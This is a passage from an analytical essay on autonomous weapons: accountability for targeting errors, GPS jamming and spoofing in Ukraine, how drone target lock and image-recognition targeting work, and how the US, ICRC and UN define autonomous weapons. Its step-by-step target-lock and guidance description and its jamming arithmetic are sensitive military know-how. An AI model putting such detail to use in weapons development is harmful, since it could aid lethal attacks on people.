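If control is spread over many people, there may be nobody to blame when something goes wrong. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In the accounts of Minab, an analyst wrote down the changes, database staff did not receive the note, planners trusted the database, the software company was not responsible for the data, and the crew that launched the missiles had only its orders to go on. Each could say that the mistake was someone else's, whereas a pilot who looks at a target and misjudges it is easy to identify.

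Ekelhof accepts part of this. She writes that spreading responsibility gives an organisation several opportunities to exercise control and apply checks and balances, but that such a complex process is prone to human error. In her view, introducing autonomous technology without thinking through its effects could lead to a lack of accountability.

A defender of distributed control can reply that even when many people share the work, authority stays with the commander, who approves each target and can refuse it. Planners also share the legal duty of precaution, and a government can owe compensation even if no individual has committed a crime. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and the United States paid $28 million to China for the building and $4.5 million to the victims.

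This reply shows that people can be held responsible, but it depends on two conditions that don't always hold. First, the checks have to be independent. If five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a mistake and work from different information, about 3% of mistakes get past all of them. If all five consult the same outdated database, they may all miss the same mistake, and the extra signatures mainly make the target look safer to strike than it is.

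Second, somebody has to establish who did what and publish the findings. In September 2026, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack on the school was a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN body. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for several months, but almost seven months after the attack the United States had neither released it nor publicly accepted responsibility.

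## Satellite jamming and weapons that recognise targets, 2022 to today

American aircraft dropped the first GPS-guided bombs on opponents who could do little to disrupt the satellite signal. But when Ukraine began firing American GPS-guided weapons, Russian units already had jammers designed to block satellite navigation, and within months some types of those weapons mostly missed.

The signal is easy to block because it is so weak. After travelling 20,200 km it delivers about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts to a receiver, going by the signal strength in RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary from a British defence institute. With simple antennas and a clear line of sight, a jammer on the ground delivers

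received power = transmitted power × (λ/4πd)²

where λ is the wavelength, 19 cm for the main GPS signal, and d is the distance. Russia's R-330Zh Zhitel reportedly transmits 10 kilowatts. At 30 km, its signal is still more than ten million times as strong as the satellite's. At 3 km, it is a hundred times stronger again.

Jamming noise leaves the weapon with only its inertial instruments, which drift. Sending false signals, known as spoofing, can do more damage. A copy of a satellite's signal that arrives a microsecond late makes the satellite seem 300 m farther away. If several false signals are consistent with each other, the receiver calculates a wrong position and the weapon turns to correct an error that doesn't exist.

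The American military GPS signal is encrypted, and a receiver that accepts only that signal ignores ordinary fake signals. But an electronic warfare expert told RUSI that a powerful jammer can drown out the encrypted signal, and might also pick it up and rebroadcast it more strongly. A receiver may be able to block signals from the jammer's direction and still receive the four satellites it needs from elsewhere in the sky, but this is harder when there are several jammers in different places.

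### Excalibur and the guided bombs

Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers with GPS and inertial navigation. A New York Times report carried by The Japan Times (2024) describes two confidential Ukrainian studies that found the shell worked well at first and then became less effective. According to Kyiv Post, the data covered nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August.

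Other accounts agree that the hit rate fell but differ on how fast. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress that it had dropped from 70% to 6% in six weeks, according to The War Zone's *JDAM-ER Winged Bombs With Seekers That Home In On GPS Jammers*. The reported costs per hit, $300,000 in January and $1.9 million in August, don't fit the percentages well. Kyiv Post also mentions one hit in 19 shells, which matches the August cost if a shell costs $100,000. At that price, a 55% hit rate would mean about $180,000 per hit, well below the reported $300,000.

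The Washington Post, which obtained Ukrainian assessments, adds that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that nobody saw where many of them landed. Kyiv Post suggests other causes, such as wrong target heights or crews who skipped some of the shell's laborious programming. Some guided shells that don't use GPS also became less effective, which GPS jamming can't explain. Still, careless programming would have to be very common to cause a fall from 55% to 6%, so jamming was probably the main cause.

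An upgrade to the JDAM, a bomb with a GPS tail kit, helped Ukraine only briefly in 2023. Ukraine first used the JDAM in February, and within weeks bombs were missing by 65 feet (20 m) to three-quarters of a mile (1.2 km). Improved guidance arrived in May, but Russia added more jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its low in July. For much of the year, the hit rate was still above 60%.

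A miss of 1.2 km is far outside the 30 m design figure for a JDAM without GPS, but that figure applies only to short flights from an accurate starting position. Ukraine received a winged version that can glide 80 km, which takes over five minutes at 250 metres per second. An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of about 500 m in that time. Ukraine's Soviet-made jets weren't built to pass a position to this bomb, and if jamming reached the aircraft too, the bomb started with the wrong position.

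Other weapons did better. Nearly 90% of the small GBU-39 bombs hit, according to the Ukrainian assessments, though a version launched from the ground failed. Britain's Storm Shadow missile also compares the terrain below with a stored map, so it depends less on satellites. HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, remained useful, but jamming could make its rockets miss by 50 feet (15 m), enough for one aimed at a pontoon bridge to land in the water. In January 2024, Ukraine's command asked for old unguided rockets, which jamming doesn't affect. These scatter bomblets over a wide area, so they can hit a target without being accurate.

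Ukrainian crews also attacked jammers with drones before firing their rockets. In 2024 the US Air Force ordered $23.6 million worth of seekers that let a JDAM home in on a jammer. The Open Source Munitions Portal has a photograph of a bomb with an extra seeker in its nose, which may be one of those seekers. The US Army has developed an anti-jam version of the guidance kit that it screws onto ordinary shells. Army Times' *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round* describes a new shell meant to stay accurate without GPS, which the army hopes to have in service by fiscal 2030.

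### Bombs that land where nobody aimed them

Russia's glide bombs are also vulnerable to jamming. Zanier and Anderson (2025), in *Countering Russia's Glide Bomb Warfare in Ukraine*, call electronic warfare the most effective countermeasure against them. Ukraine's best-known jammer, Lima, combines noise with false signals, as its maker explained in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine learned how to jam Russian bombs* (2025). Its developers say it has made incoming weapons calculate their position as somewhere in Peru.

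The company claims to have jammed 20,500 Shahed attack drones in 18 months, but nobody outside it seems to have checked that total. *Ukraine's latest defense against Russian missiles* (Melkozerova, 2026) reports a setback that there is less reason to doubt, because one of the company's own developers admitted it. In early 2025, new Russian antennas made the existing Limas ineffective, and engineers needed three months to counter them.

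The head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces acknowledges that a bomb misdirected by jamming can do more damage than the debris of one shot down in the air. Russian staff chose the original target and a Ukrainian crew switched on the jammer, but perhaps neither chose where the bomb explodes.

### Finishing an attack without a radio link

Jamming also affects weapons that people steer by radio. Since 2022, both sides have used large numbers of small drones that carry a camera and an explosive charge. The operator watches the video and flies the drone into the target. If a jammer near the target drowns out the radio signal, the operator loses the video and control of the drone during the final approach. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends, and steep dives can interrupt a satellite link.

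One solution is to unroll a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which no radio jammer can affect but which can snag or break. The other is to let the drone finish the attack with its own camera. An attack with this "target lock" goes roughly like this:

1. The operator flies the drone towards the target area and recognises, say, an armoured vehicle on the video.
2. The operator marks the vehicle on the screen. The software stores its appearance and its position in the picture.
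3. In each new picture, the software looks near the last position for the patch that matches best. It keeps updating the stored appearance, because the vehicle grows larger as the drone approaches.
4. The software converts the vehicle's place in the picture into an angle. If the camera covers 60 degrees with 640 pixels, a vehicle 32 pixels to the right of centre is about 3 degrees to the right.
5. The drone steers to intercept. A common rule in guided missiles is to turn with a sideways acceleration of N × closing speed × the rate at which the line to the target rotates, where N is usually between 3 and 5. When that line stops rotating, the two are on course to collide.
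6. The radio link fails. The software continues with the third, fourth and fifth steps until impact.

At 25 metres per second, a drone covers the last kilometre in 40 seconds. The operator chose the vehicle while looking at it, which the F-16 pilot above the clouds could not do. But if the link fails at the start of those 40 seconds and a family then walks up to the vehicle, nobody can call off the attack. Target lock is designed so that nobody has to keep watching the target, as someone had to with a laser-guided bomb.

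Like the tracking software in a tank's sight, a drone's tracker can switch by mistake to another vehicle. The drone then attacks an object that the operator never marked.

### Weapons that look for their own targets

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish between two things that people call "last mile" autonomy. In one, autonomy is a backup for a lost link, as with the target lock. In the other, which is much older than drones with cameras, the weapon makes the final selection within limits that people set beforehand.

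The American Shrike missile, first fired in the Vietnam War, homed in on the radars that guided anti-aircraft missiles. It steered by comparing the signal from different sides, as the Mk-24 torpedo had done with sound. The crew had to choose a seeker for the right frequency range before take-off. If the operators switched off the radar in time, the Shrike had nothing to follow, but later missiles such as HARM could continue towards where the signal had come from.

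Israel's Harpy, a drone with a warhead, searches for a radar to attack, whereas crews normally fired a Shrike at one they had already detected. The Harpy circles over an area and compares each signal it receives with a stored list, using features such as frequency and pulse rhythm. When a signal matches, it dives at the source. If the radar goes silent during the dive, the Harpy can climb away and resume its search.

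Radar signals make a fairly good target profile because few civilian objects transmit like a missile battery. But the profile doesn't cover the radar's surroundings. As Michael Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the radar might be on top of a school or hospital. The profile may not reveal who owns the radar either. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed air defences, so a matching signal could come from a friendly battery.

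A weapon with a camera can search for targets that transmit nothing. Developers train its software on many labelled pictures to recognise, for example, a tank. In flight, the software scores how closely each object in view matches, and the weapon attacks if the score exceeds a set threshold or moves on to the next object if it doesn't. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman describes this as comparing images with stored examples, without the operator's understanding of the situation.

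The table compares who does what in the three kinds of attack.

| Task | Drone with a marked target | Drone that searches by camera | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator, on video | Software, in an area people chose | Radar receiver, in an area people chose |
| Identify | Operator | Software, from images | Software, from radar signals |
| Decide to attack | Operator, looking at the target | Whoever launches it, before seeing the target | Whoever launches it, before the radar has transmitted |
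| Steer in flight | Operator, then software | Software | Software |
| Assess | Often the crew of another drone | Often the crew of another drone | Other people, afterwards |

### What is in use

Many Ukrainian drones have a target lock, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He says that every system on the battlefield still has a human in the loop to a large extent (УНІАН, *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian summary of a Business Insider report). LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the use of drones with artificial intelligence was still growing in October 2026.

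In an intermediate kind of weapon, the software points out a target and a person approves it, as the US Army planned for its tanks. One user told Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, that the software draws a box around a target a kilometre away that a person might not see.

There is less evidence for weapons that search entirely on their own. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks, an operation it called Spider's Web. Ukraine says the drones hit 41 aircraft. It also says that some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of artificial intelligence, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. If so, software made the final recognition, but the task was easy because people had chosen the airfields and the route, and few other objects on a bomber base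 look like bombers.

Ukraine's defence ministry says a drone called LITAVR "identifies the target" and guides itself to impact. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, advertises a module that stays precise after the drone loses its link to the operator, even against a moving target. These are claims by a government promoting its industry and a company selling a product. Independently checked hit rates for camera-guided drones don't seem to be public, so their accuracy can't be compared with the Excalibur figures.

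Some people in the field doubt that weapons that search for targets will soon work over long distances. One expert told UNN that an operator would still need to guide the drone to the target's area before it starts searching. A drone sent 200 km on its own might develop a fault and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

### Hitting the wrong thing accurately

Suppose a drone searching for targets flies over a road with one military vehicle and 20 civilian trucks. Its software detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian trucks as military. On average, the software raises 0.95 true alarms and 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm, so about half of its alarms are wrong.

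If a soldier checks each alarm, as the US Army promised for its ATLAS software, a false alarm mainly wastes time. A drone that attacks by itself may strike at the first alarm. The table below shows the results if the drone passes the vehicles in random order, looks once at each, and makes each mistake independently of the others. The second row assumes a higher threshold, so the software misses more military vehicles but flags fewer trucks.

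| Detects / wrongly flags | Hits the military vehicle | Hits a civilian truck | Doesn't attack | Hits a civilian truck if no military vehicle is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% | 60% | 39% | 2% | 64% |
| 80% / 1% | 72% | 11% | 16% | 18% |

On the stricter setting, the drones hit the military vehicle more often, although they detect it less often, because fewer of them are wasted on trucks. The last column matters most to the commander. If the intelligence is out of date and the military vehicle has left, the first drone has a 64% chance of hitting a civilian truck. A person who chooses the area and the time therefore still greatly influences the result, even without choosing the vehicle.

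Real mistakes aren't independent, which can make things better or worse. If the software misidentifies one model of truck as a rocket launcher, it may flag every truck of that model and no others. A second look won't help much, because it is likely to repeat the mistake.

Circular error probable doesn't measure this kind of error, because a drone that mistakes a bread van for its target and hits the middle of the van has not missed its aim point. With a GPS-guided bomb, planners can estimate the harm to civilians around one known point. If a drone searches a square 5 km on each side, they have to consider everything in the square that might resemble the target, including things that arrive after launch. The square is about 9,000 times as large as a circle with a radius of 30 m.

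### How well recognisers work outside training

The 95% and 5% in the example are invented, and real values are hard to find. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile that can reportedly lock on to targets by itself in an emergency, using software trained on more than 800,000 images. They calculate that these images would make less than ten hours of film and question whether that is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, as they partly concede, because carefully chosen still pictures can show far more variety than film of that length. But the number of images is little help in judging reliability unless we also know how many were taken in snow, at dusk or through a camouflage net.

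Results from related software suggest that conditions such as snow can greatly reduce accuracy. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. The Maven software they were using was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The soldiers were still wrong about one time in six, when no missile was in flight.

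An unfamiliar viewing angle can damage target recognition just as much. In 2021 Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described an experimental program trained to find a missile in pictures taken at a slant. On pictures taken from almost straight above, it was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence score was 90%. Requiring a higher confidence score would not have fixed this, because the wrong answers also scored highly. The viewing angle changes in the same way when a drone trained on pictures from level flight dives on its target.

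Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes eight US Marines who tried to reach a camera system undetected after it had been trained for days to detect people. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. A person would have noticed a moving cardboard box at once, but this was an informal trial of one early system.

All three results are several years old and come from officials' remarks or an anecdote rather than published trials. Newer recognisers may be much better, but comparable tests of the software on today's drones don't seem to be public. Even a good result might not last long. Patt estimates that a new weapon in Ukraine works at its best for about two weeks before countermeasures appear, and crews can disguise a vehicle with nets or planks, or put out a wooden decoy. A decoy only wastes the attacker's drone.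 Civilians are at risk if the enemy starts moving ammunition in ordinary delivery vans and the developers add those vans to the target list, because the software will also flag vans delivering bread.

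## Where official definitions draw the line, 2012 to November 2026

Before governments can restrict drones that find their own targets, they must say how those drones differ from weapons that have been in service for decades. The main attempts are a US Defense Department directive, a definition by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a description that a United Nations expert group agreed in September 2026.

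### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack, and engaging it means attacking it.

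A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" single targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Scharre and Horowitz use the term in the same way, and the directive also lets the weapon time the shot. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon sent against the five tanks in a certain field is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any tank of that model within 5 km has to be autonomous.

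The directive also classes some homing missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics meant to keep other targets out of the sensor's view. So the classification depends on how crews are supposed to use the missile as well as what its sensor can do.

The 2012 definition, quoted in *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, said "human operator" where the 2023 one says "operator". The directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) points out, so the change is less alarming than it looks. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, still described it as Pentagon policy when he spoke to Schneider in 2026.

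The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic testing and a legal review. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that approval if there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit these waivers and noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

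Horowitz stresses that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Separate guidance and the law of war govern the decision to use force. A weapon can therefore pass the review even if nobody will approve each of its strikes.

### The ICRC's broader definition

In 2016 the ICRC defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets "without human intervention". It made the definition broad enough to include weapons already in service so that governments could study what makes some of them acceptable and apply the answer to new ones.

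Some governments and experts wanted a narrower definition that separated "autonomous" weapons from "highly automated" ones. The ICRC replied that many experts see no clear technical difference between the two, and that both raise the same legal and ethical questions. Phalanx supports that reply, because its computer only checks speeds and headings against fixed limits, yet nobody approves each target in automatic mode.

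The ICRC's definition has no exception for weapons fired at a specific group of targets that a person has chosen. The ICRC describes existing missiles and torpedoes as already having a level of autonomy if they are fired into an area and then pick an object there with their own sensors. Under the American directive, the same missile could count as semi-autonomous if the crew had chosen the group of ships it was flying towards.

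### The wording agreed in September 2026

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the group's June draft, which covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. The Greek news site InfoCom reports that the agreed text uses nearly the same description and includes several weapons working together. The word "identify" adds little to the American wording, because the directive already defines selection as a form of identification.

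An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), clarifies two points that the short definition leaves open. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has set the parameters of its targets, so giving a Harpy a list of radar signals would not exclude it. Weapons that only destroy objects also count, even though the group's subject is "lethal" autonomous weapons.

Shortly before the group adopted the text, its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how states should read it. According to an automatic transcript by the United Nations, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description. A weapon's purpose and primary function don't matter, and the group had considered but not adopted wording based on them.

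He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which the text uses to separate targets people have chosen from targets the system chooses. People must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a category, and the system works out which objects belong to it and which to attack, the weapon falls under the description. This closely resembles the American distinction between five particular tanks and a model of tank.

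The emphasis on capability is further from the American approach. Suppose a homing missile would attack any suitable ship it found, but its makers and crews intend it only for ships they have already chosen. Under the directive, it can count as semi-autonomous because of that intention. On the Chair's reading the intention is irrelevant, although the crew's choice of a specific group might still take the missile out of the category of autonomous weapons. He said states should read the two parts together, which means they could disagree about this missile.

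### Six weapons compared

The table shows whether each weapon counts as autonomous. The entries are interpretations, because none of the definitions names a particular weapon. The American column treats the Israeli Harpy as if it were in US service.

| Weapon | US directive (2023) | ICRC (2016) | UN expert group (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised tank gun | No, a person selects the target | No | No |
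| Proximity-fuzed shell | No, the directive leaves out unguided munitions | Probably not | Probably not |
| JDAM | No, semi-autonomous | No | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes, but exempt from senior approval | Yes | Yes, unless states later exclude it |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that searches for vehicles by vision | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The proximity-fuzed shell is the least certain entry. Its fuze detects an aircraft and sets off the explosive without human intervention, so a very literal reading of the ICRC's definition could include it. But the gun crew have already chosen the aircraft, and the shell cannot turn towards another. The fuze reacts to any aircraft it passes, without identifying it.

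A JDAM falls outside all three definitions because it flies to stored coordinates and cannot choose a different target. The JDAMs that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake were no more autonomous than any other JDAM. These definitions therefore offer no protection against mistakes that staff make earlier in targeting.

Mines fit the ordinary meaning of the American definition because they attack without further intervention once armed, so the directive excludes them by name. It also excludes laser-guided munitions, which it treats as manually guided by an operator.

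The three definitions agree almost completely on these six weapons. All three put Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, in the same category as a drone with image-recognition software, though the drone may be much harder to control. Both count as autonomous because they select targets, regardless of their age or software, whereas a person selects the targets for the tank gun and the JDAM.

### Exemptions for defensive weapons

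A government that wanted to ban the searching drone but keep the Phalanx gun would find it awkward to put both in one category. The United States deals with this by exempting some defensive weapons from senior approval. The exemption covers weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack only materiel (equipment rather than people). A similar exemption covers weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles.

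These weapons still count as autonomous and need testing and a legal review. Supervision means the operator must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. With Phalanx, the operator has only a few seconds to do so. The exemption also depends on the weapon's intended target. A Patriot battery defending a base against ballistic missiles would probably qualify, but the Patriot battery that hit a US Navy jet in 2003 was also meant to attack a missile.

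The ICRC offers no such exemption, pointing out that the rules on attacks do not distinguish between offensive and defensive ones. It accepts that some missile defences may be predictable enough to use lawfully. They do one task against a limited type of target, stay in one place, operate for a limited time and let people switch them off. A weapon that searches a wide area for hours lacks most of these limits.

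In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed adding two rules to the UN group's text, one prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and one restricting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, but a delivery van becomes a lawful target only through its use, such as carrying ammunition. Phalanx would comply with both rules when it fires at missiles, and a drone that searches only for tanks might too. A drone with delivery vans on its target list would break the second rule.

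The UN group postponed the question. Its December 2025 draft mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Turkey's statement on the last day shows that the final description still leaves room for future understandings. Turkey also said it did not read the text as ruling out autonomous self-protection within limits a person had authorised beforehand.

### Anthropic and "fully autonomous weapons"

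In early 2026 the American AI company Anthropic and the US defence department fell out, in part over what Anthropic called "fully autonomous weapons". According to Horowitz, Anthropic said that autonomous weapons can make sense but that its own technology, large language models such as Claude, was not ready for use in them. Anthropic therefore drew its line according to how reliable the software was, whereas the department's directive draws it according to who selects the target, whatever the software. The directive defines "autonomous", "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons, but not "fully autonomous" ones, and Horowitz complains that nobody knows what that phrase means. Phalanx, for example, is autonomous under the directive, but it is not fully autonomous if "fully" means that nobody can intervene. Horowitz also says that, as far as he knows, the Pentagon was not asking for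 language models in autonomous weapons. He is not a neutral judge of the directive, but his account suggests that the two sides were arguing about a possible future request and using different terms for it.

### What the states decided in November 2026

The expert group's September report was meant to prepare a decision by the member states. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes its statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It also lists what disappeared from the final version, after the United States, Russia and others insisted on changes:

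- references to the design and development of the weapons
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- the wider scope of all international law, which the text narrowed to international humanitarian law

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has reason to stress the losses. But the December 2025 draft did contain instructions for states to take the prohibitions into account in design and development, and to give "due regard" to ethics. At the session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria also complained about late changes by a few delegations.

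The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries supported binding rules. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal.

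Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to its president in a report by Yeni Şafak. Under the new mandate, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it is due to recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Anews notes that the instrument could be a binding protocol to the CCW, though this is not guaranteed.

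Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC said in a statement quoted by Anews that the conference had missed an opportunity. It pointed out that 163 states had backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. That is many more than asked for binding rules in Geneva, possibly because an "instrument" does not have to be binding.

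### Is existing law enough?

Nobody in these talks seems to dispute that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether states need anything more.

Russia opposes additional restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons. In September its delegate told the other states that he saw no convincing arguments for them, and that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. In November it led the opposition to a negotiating mandate, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately obstructing the talks.

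The United States also opposed binding rules, though the same diplomats said its delegates sought a compromise. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both countries prefer national guidelines, and that Washington wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement. That position implies that existing law is enough if each state adds its own policy, as the Pentagon has done with its directive. Horowitz supports this view by arguing that the law of war and American law already make people responsible for any use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system.

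Supporters of a treaty think general duties leave too much unclear. Austria argued in September that states need legal clarity, because many separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

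The ICRC holds that existing law already limits autonomous weapons but that states should add binding rules. Its proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would largely spell out what the law already requires, because an attacker who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can hardly respect distinction or proportionality. Its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go further, because the law allows armed forces to attack enemy soldiers. The ban would make these weapons illegal even if they never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

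## Whether autonomous weapons are a new control problem

The dispute over new rules depends partly on whether people who launch an autonomous weapon give up a kind of control they kept over earlier weapons. Some writers think nothing basic has changed, because people wrote the software. Others argue that any standard of control has to fit weapons already in service, or that people now exercise control earlier, when they approve targets and test weapons. Those who see a break with the past point out that the user no longer knows what the weapon will hit.

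### Decisions made in advance

Tim McFarland, who works on the law of autonomous weapons, makes the case for continuity in *Autonomous weapons and human control*, a post on the ICRC's law blog. He argues that, apart from malfunctions, software determines everything an autonomous weapon does, that people wrote that software, including any part that allows the weapon to learn, and that a computer running a program carries out a process its programmers defined. He concludes that a commander who uses such a weapon is choosing a process that someone settled beforehand over a decision that someone makes during the attack, rather than a machine's decision over a human one.

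The older machines apply decisions that people made earlier, through cams in Sperry's anti-aircraft directors and through speed and heading limits in Phalanx.

The argument is weaker when we ask which people made the decision. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the system's overly broad rules identified the jet as a missile. The second lieutenant whose battery it was had not written those rules. One reader of McFarland's post asked whether a programmer's design choices correspond to the judgement that a particular object is a military target. The Tornado incident suggests that they do not always.

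The argument is harder to defend for learned behaviour. Engineers choose the pictures, labels and training method, but nobody writes the rule by which a trained recogniser tells a tank from a bus. That rule comes from a very large number of values set during training. The US Air Force's experimental missile finder failed on pictures taken from above, which its developers did not intend when they chose its training pictures.

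McFarland replies that developers would have to limit what a weapon can learn and test the result like any other program. He leaves open whether they must foresee every change in its behaviour or only keep that behaviour within acceptable limits. The second standard is more realistic, but human control then depends on how good the tests are, and the fact that people wrote the code adds little to it.

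A process settled in advance also can't allow for anything its designers failed to foresee. This problem is old, since a ship could always turn after the guns had fired, but with a laser-guided bomb a person could respond to a surprise by moving the laser spot. McFarland would answer that attackers must still call off an attack if circumstances change, so a commander may not use an autonomous weapon where doing so would make that duty impossible to meet. This seems right as a statement of the law, but it accepts that the weapon is unsuitable for some attacks that a person watching the target could carry out.

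McFarland also concedes that operators may end up making broader, "more policy-like" decisions and leaving the choice of individual targets to the software. Those who see a break with the past describe much the same change but disagree with him about whether it matters.

Nathan Wood (2026), who works on military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, uses the history of aiming to argue that autonomous weapons continue an existing practice of handing tasks to machines. He writes that artillery stabilisers reduced the need to keep recalibrating guns, and that GPS removed the need for bomber crews to sight their targets by eye. These examples support his argument less than he wants, because a stabiliser takes over a task of skill, whereas a drone that searches for vehicles takes over identification, which is a task of judgement. Phalanx and the Harpy are better precedents, but both have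 much simpler things to recognise.

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Elke Schwarz rejects the assumption that autonomous weapons are merely tools that carry out their users' wishes. She starts from Norbert Wiener, who in the 1940s had tried to predict how bomber pilots would fly and by 1960 was warning that machines could exceed some of their designers' limitations. Schwarz argues that the operator of a weapon with artificial intelligence is one part of a network of sensors, data links and software. The software selects what the operator sees and leaves little time to consider it, so the operator has less and less scope for moral judgement. She adds that the designers of some learning systems can specify the goal but cannot follow how the machine reaches it.

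Her point about operators is convincing, but it isn't specific to artificial intelligence. The radar crews of 1944 saw only an echo, and the captain of the Vincennes acted on what others told him about a display. Her point is therefore a reason to worry about many existing systems, and weaker evidence that autonomous weapons are a new control problem.

### Weapons already in use

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace it to a 2013 paper on British policy by the campaign group Article 36. That paper set three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for attacking an object and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry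 out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons, proposed a stricter standard. It required a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to stop the attack quickly.

Horowitz and Scharre reject that version with an argument from existing weapons:

1. Campaigners want the standard to show what is new about autonomous weapons.
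2. People have fought without a full view of the target area since at least the catapult, and nobody could call back a thrown rock.
3. A standard that such weapons fail has hardly ever applied in war, so it can't show what autonomy changes.

Horowitz and Scharre's main modern example is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on information from machines. They still count this as meaningful control because the pilot uses what he knows about the missile, the target and the situation to judge whether to fire. They contrast him with a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light comes on, firing a weapon each time without knowing anything about the attack.

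From such cases they derive three components of meaningful human control:

- people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they do is lawful
- designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that people can control it effectively

Existing practice will tend to meet a standard drawn from it, even though that practice may be deficient. Horowitz and Scharre list defensive systems that fire under human supervision among the weapons people already control. Yet in a footnote they give the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real example of an error for which perhaps nobody was responsible. Bode and Watts draw the opposite lesson from the same systems, which is that armed forces got used to weak supervision without ever having to defend it.

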